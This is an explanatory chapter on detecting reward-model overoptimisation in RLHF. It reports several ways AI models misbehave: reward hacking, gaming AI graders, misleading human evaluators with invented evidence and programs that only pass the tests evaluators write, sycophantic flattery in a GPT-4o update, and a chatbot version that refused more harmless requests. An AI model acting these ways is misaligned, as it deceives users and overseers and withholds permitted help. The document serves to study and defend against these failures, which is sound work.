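DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

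The missing formula for data came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

They tested how peak gain depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a straight line explained only 57%. Adding comparisons therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 10.6, which supports a KL limit only 1.4 higher and a gain about 7% larger.

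This result applies to collecting more labels of the same kind. All 300,000 pairs came from a fixed reference policy, and the proof assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, which includes refreshing, to future work. The slow growth in their result is a reason to collect the next labels on the updated policy's responses instead.

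### Version 12 of Meta's chatbot

Overoptimisation also happens in live products. Before releasing each version of Meta's character chatbot, Nie and colleagues calculate a reward-model win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's response above the old version's. In November 2024, version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from staff and contractors who test the model. In the A/B test that followed, engagement depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and engagement breadth did not change.

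The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to user traffic and moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They decided that the win rate for later versions should stay below 65%, ideally at about 60%.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Change in engagement depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +18.2 |
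| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +5.0 |

The 65% limit would have blocked two of the best releases, versions 11 and 14, which both exceeded it on user traffic, although Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 all kept to it. In this table, the gap between the two kinds of traffic is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version. But only one of the eight releases clearly failed, so any threshold is partly a guess.

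A limit of 65% also can't transfer to another project, because the win rate depends on how often the developer releases. If each version beats the previous one 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that it beats the version two releases earlier 69% of the time. A team that made the same progress but skipped every second release would therefore exceed the limit with every release. With a more accurate reward model, the win rate could also be high simply because the new version is much better. Each developer has to set a limit from its own record of predicted and actual results, and revise it when the reward model, the prompts or the release schedule changes.

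### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

The checks below run roughly from the easiest to the most informative. In the 2022 project that introduced iterated online RLHF, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score the results. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the first model's score rose increasingly above the second's. This gap opened sooner with smaller reward models.

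In the example of 16 equally good responses, a second model with independent errors would on average rate the winner no higher than the rest, showing that the whole 1.77 points was error. In practice, the developer first shifts both models' scores to average zero on the same held-out responses, which removes the arbitrary offsets. The developer stops when the second model's score stops rising. A gap between the two scores is normal and doesn't by itself mean the policy is getting worse.

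The method leaves only half the data for training the policy. A developer can later train a reward model on all the data, and the stopping point found with half should then be cautious, since more data moves the peak outward.

The check misses any error that both models learn from their halves of the data. The two models learn from the same annotators and prompts, and usually start from the same language model. For example, Nie and colleagues also evaluated version 12 with a different type of reward model, a pairwise one, but it missed the problem and gave version 12 a 66.8% win rate on user traffic. They found the problem by looking at different traffic.

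The prompts can also make this check misleading. On held-out prompts, Anthropic's reward model predicted larger improvements than crowdworkers reported, but much of the discrepancy disappeared when the researchers scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations. The held-out prompts contained earlier replies written by other models, whereas in real use the new policy writes every reply. Chatbot developers should therefore run this check on whole conversations with the current policy.

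### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble can be a safeguard during training as well as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models and combined the five scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

Suppose five models score response A at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and response B at 1.8, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0. B has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.0, because of a single high score. A has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1.8, and also ranks higher when half the variance is subtracted from the average, 2.0 to 1.7.

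With a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, best-of-n sampling still overoptimised when it used the average of the reward models' scores. It did not overoptimise when it used the lowest score or the variance-penalised score, even when choosing among 12,500 responses. With PPO, these two scores reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

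Ensembles miss errors that all their members share. If each of five models has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and they all overrate some feature by 0.5, averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.45 but leaves the shared error at 0.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not stop for this reason. Ensembles of reward models that started from separately pre-trained language models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which is how Coste and colleagues built theirs. Few developers can pre-train several language models, but many could build an ensemble from different open models.

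The developer can use disagreement as a warning by comparing the average spread of the scores on the current policy's responses with the spread on the starting policy's responses. If the spread rises sharply on one group of prompts, the developer can check that group first.

### KL divergence and training loss

Training software usually reports KL divergence, so monitoring it takes no extra work. It is useful for comparing runs that use the same method and similar reward models. If annotators found that quality peaked at a KL divergence of 30 in the last round, a run that reaches 60 in this round is worth checking early.

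KL divergence values are not comparable between methods. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9, while PPO needs a far higher one to reach the same gold score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO earned clearly less reward than best-of-n at a given KL divergence.

KL divergence also measures change of any kind, harmful or not. If the reference policy used 1,000 different opening phrases equally often and the new policy always uses one of them, the KL divergence rises by 6.9, even if the choice of phrase doesn't matter to anyone. If the new policy always gives a dangerous answer on one prompt in 1,000, where the reference policy gave that answer once in a million times, the KL divergence rises by only 0.014.

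A KL penalty does not remove the need for monitoring. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a reward-hacking detector raised an alarm gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a standard reward model and a KL penalty.

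Training loss is a poor sign of reward hacking because it levels off at about the same point in good and bad runs. In *EvalStop* (2026), a rule that stopped runs when the loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and stopped 24.7% of the healthy runs. A rule based on an outside evaluation stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped had reward hacking.

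### Style statistics

Shared errors often involve something easy to count, such as length, lists, emojis or a stock phrase. Nie and colleagues compare these features between preferred and rejected responses in the labelled data, then track them in the policy's output after each training stage. This helps show whether annotators' choices justify a change. If preferred responses are 5% longer than rejected ones but the policy's responses have become 60% longer, those choices probably don't justify the full increase.

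Counting specific behaviours can reveal regressions that overall preference comparisons miss. Annotators preferred version 5 of Meta's chatbot to version 4 in 52% of comparisons, and the reward model did so in 57.6%. Yet on internal traffic, the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused had risen from 17% to 29%.

Nie and colleagues describe emoji use as having spiked in versions 11 and 12, but the share of responses with at least one emoji was 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12, both lower than in version 10. That share can stay flat while the number of emojis per response climbs, so both are worth recording. Style statistics also detect only the features someone chose to count. For example, they can miss an invented court case in a legal answer, because it changes neither the length nor the formatting.

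### Human labels on the highest-scoring responses

The most direct check is to have people evaluate the responses that the reward model scores highest. This is more efficient than evaluating random responses. If an overrated feature appears in 5% of all responses but 40% of the highest-scoring ones, a random sample of 400 would contain about 20 examples of it, while a sample of 400 from the highest-scoring responses would contain about 160.

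1. Choose 400 prompts that the reward model has not trained on, covering the main uses of the product.
2. Sample 16 responses to each from the current policy. Keep the highest-scoring one and one chosen at random from the rest.
3. Have annotators compare the two without seeing the scores.
4. Compare the annotators' choices with the win rate that the reward model's scores predict.

Suppose the scores predict that the top response will win 80% of the time, but it wins 62%. The standard error is 2.4 points, so chance can't explain the 18-point shortfall. With 100 prompts from each of four uses, the standard error for each use is about 5 points, small enough to show whether a shortfall that large affects all four or only one.

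This test checks whether the reward model's scores can be trusted, but a policy can be better than its predecessor even when those scores are inflated. Annotators should therefore also compare the new policy's ordinary responses with those of the released version and of an earlier checkpoint from the same run. About 380 comparisons are enough to confirm a 55% preference.

Even this check can miss rare failures. If the policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including one. Human labels also miss any mistake the annotators themselves make.

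### Choosing what to do

The developer can run the automatic checks and save checkpoints throughout training. When the second reward model's score stops rising, or any other check changes abruptly, the developer can send annotators responses from that checkpoint and the latest one. If the automatic checks and a careful human comparison give different results, the developer should rely on the human comparison unless the annotators lack the knowledge to judge.

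Rolling back the policy doesn't repair the reward model. The failed version's highest-scoring responses are valuable for repairing it because they show where its scores are wrong.

| What people find | What the automatic checks typically show | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer the new policy about as often as the scores predict, in every main use | Second reward model's score still rising; no unexplained change in style | Deploy, starting with an A/B test |
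| Annotators prefer an earlier checkpoint to the latest one | Second reward model's score has levelled off or fallen | Stop earlier and use the better checkpoint |
| The scores are far too high for one kind of prompt or response | Ensemble spread or a style statistic has jumped there | Collect labels in the affected region and retrain the reward model before training further |
| The released version does worse than its predecessor in an A/B test, or causes serious harm | Any result, including no warning at all | Roll back, then label the failed version's highest-scoring responses |

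## When annotators or AI judges cannot tell which response is better

New labels can correct a reward model only if annotators can tell which responses it scores too highly. When annotators also mistake a wrong answer for a right one, their labels reinforce the reward model's error, and the next refresh round makes that kind of answer more common.

### Why more labels don't cure a shared misjudgement

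Annotators choose by the quality they perceive, which is the true reward plus a bias:

$$r_{\text{perceived}}(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + b(x, y)$$

Here $b(x, y)$ is the amount by which annotators as a group overrate the response.

If a persuasive wrong answer is worse than the correct one by 1 but annotators overrate it by 2, it seems better to them by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they then choose it 73% of the time, compared with 27% without the bias.

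Random label noise averages out as labels accumulate, but this bias doesn't. The true gap is −1, yet after 100 comparisons of this kind the estimated gap is about +1, with a standard error of 0.23. After 10,000 it is still about +1, with a standard error of 0.02. Majority voting makes the labels less accurate. A single annotator picks the correct answer 27% of the time, compared with 18% for a majority of three and 6.5% for a majority of nine.

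With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. A policy that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time now gives it 45% of the time. Accurate labels would have reduced that rate to 1.5%. If the same annotators then compare the two policies, they prefer the new one 58% of the time, so it looks like an improvement. Annotators without the bias would prefer it only 42% of the time.

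Refreshing the data can speed up the shift toward wrong answers. The share of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer rises from 18% to 50%, so each new batch measures the mistaken gap more precisely. If every round also measures the KL penalty from the last policy instead of the original one, the odds of a wrong answer rise by another factor of 7.4 each time, and after three rounds 98% of the answers are wrong.

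Wrong answers also differ in how persuasive they are. Suppose every wrong answer is worse than the correct one by 1. Half of the policy's wrong answers are obviously wrong, and annotators rate them without bias. The other half are persuasive, and annotators overrate them by 2. The optimal policy makes the persuasive answers about 55 times as common as the obvious ones. Annotators are as careful as before, but when they compare a wrong answer with a correct one, they now pick the wrong one 72% of the time, up from 50%.

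### An early demonstration and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the task's tests (34 on average).

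They trained 7-billion-parameter models using PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

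Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. In all three settings, they approved more of the outputs from after training, although those outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after (%) |
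|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar evaluations | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The last column covers only tasks that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first setting, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance after the model was trained. They did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

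Wen and colleagues kept the reward fixed throughout training instead of refreshing the labels, and people judged only the initial and final models. The experiment therefore can't show whether the problem grows or shrinks over several refresh rounds. It does suggest that a first batch of new labels collected after training might be unreliable, since the people providing them would have been wrong about half the time.

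Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on the cause of these results in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original code cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

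Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with the full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

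Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators can't read a long source for every answer. That is a fair description of much annotation work, though the original paper doesn't mention the choice. Hiding most of the story from the policy is harder to defend, because it left the policy with little to learn except how to sound right. The human results still show that such a model can badly mislead people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces one. They also suggest an easy first step when labels look unreliable, which is to check whether the policy, the reward model and the annotators all have the material they need to identify the right answer.

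### How a flattering model passed its tests

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

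A simple mixture of two signals shows how that can happen suddenly. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and users' ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal a weight of $1-w$, the flattering answer's lead is

$$2w - (1 - w) = 3w - 1.$$

The honest answer still scores higher at a weight of 30%, but the flattering one scores higher at 40%. Testing each change separately could miss this switch if two changes each raise the effective weight slightly and only together push it past one third.

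The model generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it decided to release the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

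The A/B test and the new reward both largely measured whether users liked the response at the time, so the test could not act as an independent check. A larger test would have measured the same thing more precisely. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Unlike the users, the expert testers knew OpenAI's written description of how the model should behave, and they spent a long time testing it for problems.

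OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations and would block a release on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. A smaller team can do the equivalent by deciding before testing which reviewer objections will stop a release, because a vague impression is easy to overrule once the test results look favourable.

### AI judges with the same blind spot

An AI judge can label every pair in every round, but it then applies its biases to every pair. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 75% of the time reach 84% by majority vote when their errors are independent, but stay at 75% when they all err on the same pairs.

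A developer can use pairs with known answers to measure how often two judges are wrong on the same pair. If each judge errs 25% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 6% of the pairs. If both are wrong on 20%, the second judge adds little, even if a different company makes it.

Each round of training against the same judge gives the policy another chance to learn what that judge overrates. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing OpenAI's latest model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish what caused the behavior, but it describes the symptom to look for. A rising score from the judge that supplied the labels is poor evidence of progress. As with the second reward model,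 the developer should reserve a second judge for evaluation and add some human labels.

The risk is greater when a model judges its own work. A misconception that led it to write a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. The model may also prefer a response in its own style to a better one in another style.

Such a preference does the most damage when a batch mixes the policy's responses with outside ones. If the policy wrote both responses in a pair, the judge's general liking for the policy's style largely cancels out. But suppose a skilled writer's response is better by 0.5 and the judge overrates the policy's by 1. The writer's response should win 62% of the time but wins 38%. Training on these labels teaches the policy to avoid the better examples the developer paid for. Hiding who wrote each response doesn't solve this, because the judge can respond to style alone. Comparing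 the judge's choices with human choices on 400 mixed pairs would expose an error of this size.

If the judge and the policy share weights, the judge can also change as the policy trains. As training makes a phrase more likely, the judge may also rate it more highly. A frozen copy of the judge prevents this but keeps any biases it started with.

### Choosing between research proposals

Some judgements are hard for both people and models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other.

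The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models were also statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Strength on those benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement on this task.

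The human figure is also an estimate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues used the score of one randomly chosen researcher from the two in the other discussion pair, so the two scores being compared may come from different people. On the 50 proposal pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply only to proposal pairs that the researchers found easy to separate.

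Before discussion and filtering, agreement was 53%. If researchers' errors were independent, each would have been right about 62% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% on preferences held with strong confidence, which under the same assumption would mean that each was right 80% of the time. Settling which of two kinds of proposal is better would take about 7 comparisons at 80% accuracy, instead of about 60 at 62%. But researchers could also agree because they share a fashionable but mistaken view, and the benchmark doesn't test which proposals would have led to useful results.

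### Letting annotators say that they can't judge

A "cannot judge" option spares annotators from guessing. The confidence filter in TASTE is the closest thing to a test of this option, but Baig and colleagues report a 15-point gain for discussion and filtering together, so the filter's own contribution is unclear.

The option removes only the pairs that annotators know they can't judge. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers more often marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained, so a confidence filter would have kept those labels. The student programmers were mostly 75% confident in their mistakes, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard, so a strict filter would have caught more of their mistakes.

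Pay can also discourage an honest "cannot judge". Wen and colleagues paid the programmers $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for saying they were unsure. Someone with no idea which verdict was correct would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 more than by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they caution against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. To reserve firm answers for people who are at least 75% sure, a developer could use test pairs with known answers and pay $4 for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and $3 for "cannot judge". Annotators could collect the $3 without reading the responses, so the developer should also watch how often each annotator uses the option.

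Someone still needs to look at the pairs marked "cannot judge". If the developer drops them, the reward model has to extrapolate on the subjects people find hardest, and the policy continues to train on its scores.

### Specialists and AI critiques

Specialists are worth their price when the problem is bias. At illustrative prices of $1.80 per ordinary comparison and $50 per specialist comparison, $18,000 buys 10,000 ordinary labels or 360 specialist ones. In the example of the persuasive wrong answer, the ordinary labels give a gap of +1 with a standard error of 0.02. Specialists with no bias would give −1 with a standard error of 0.12, which is less precise but has the right sign. If random noise were the only problem, the 10,000 ordinary labels would be a much better purchase.

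However, expertise does not guarantee a good label. Wen and colleagues' programmers had relevant experience and were still misled, and the researchers in TASTE barely agreed before they talked. Both groups had limited time. A developer who hires specialists should therefore also pay for time to check sources and, when a pair is disputed, to discuss it with a second specialist. Each should record a judgement independently first, so that the developer can see how much the discussion changed their judgements.

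An AI critique offers cheaper help by pointing to a possible error, such as a passage that contradicts the answer. The annotator then has to check one objection and not the whole response. Suppose a critique exposes a fraction $f$ of the persuasive wrong answers and removes the bias completely whenever it does. Annotators then choose the wrong answer with probability

$$0.27f + 0.73(1 - f).$$

This falls below 50% only when $f$ exceeds one half. A critic that finds 80% of the errors brings it down to 36%, but with one that finds 30%, the labels still favor the wrong response more often than not. The calculation leaves out false objections to correct answers, which could also do harm.

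There is little evidence that critiques help evaluators judge misleading answers. Wen and colleagues list several ways to assist evaluators, including critiques and debates between models, and note that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic built from the same model as the policy may miss the policy's errors for the same reason the policy made them. Before using critiques throughout a refresh round, a developer can test them on a few hundred pairs that specialists have already judged, showing critiques to half of the annotators and checking whether that half is right more often than the other. The set should include persuasive wrong answers from the current policy, since almost any critic would look useful on obvious errors.

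### Checking answers and outcomes

When a program or measurement can determine the correct answer, annotators and AI judges don't need to give an opinion. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct, instead of on an imitation of human judgement, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

An objective check can also be biased. Rewarding a model for passing the two simplest tests produced programs that passed them but failed harder ones. In one example, a program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The developer should keep some tests out of training and replace them once the policy has had many attempts at similar ones.

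Research tasks show how much a measurable result can matter. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On TASTE, by contrast, models scored near chance at predicting researchers' opinions of proposals. Models in TasteVal learned the result of each experiment before planning the next, while models in TASTE had only the text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this feedback, because designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills.

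Some answers can be checked only later. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals from literature ending in 2025, then compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Published work is an imperfect standard, since a good idea may go unpublished and a popular one may be poor. But this comparison does not depend on whether a proposal sounds convincing to its first reader.

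Labels that take months to collect arrive too late for a weekly refresh round, so delayed checks work better as an audit. A developer could save a random sample of the policy's advice, find out later how it turned out, and compare the outcomes with the original labels. If annotators consistently preferred advice that turned out badly, they need new instructions before labeling another batch. The sample has to be random because people who report back on their own may be unusually pleased or angry.

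### Taking a smaller step where judgement is weak

When none of these remedies is available, the developer can limit how far the policy moves on the affected prompts. In the example of the persuasive wrong answer, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 means that the odds of a wrong answer grow by a factor of 1.65 instead of 7.4, so the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 15% instead of 45%.

Applying the larger $\beta$ everywhere would weaken training on prompts where annotators judge correctly. If a bad answer is worse by 1 and annotators see this, training at $\beta = 0.5$ reduces its share from 10% to 1.5%, but training at $\beta = 2$ reduces it only to 6.3%. A separate weight $\beta(x)$ for each kind of prompt would work better, set low where specialists confirm the annotators' choices and high where they don't. Because the exact solution of the penalised objective treats each prompt separately,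 a high weight on medical questions would not in principle slow learning on summaries.

In a real language model all prompts share the same weights, so a habit learned on summaries can spread to medical answers even if the developer penalises movement on medical prompts. The argument for varying the penalty comes from the formula, and the studies of misleading answers give it no direct experimental support. A smaller step also still moves the policy in the wrong direction, so over enough rounds the policy can drift towards the persuasive answer, particularly if the developer measures the penalty from the previous round's policy. If specialists disagree with the annotators more often than they agree on some kind of prompt, the developer should remove those prompts from preference training until better labels are available.
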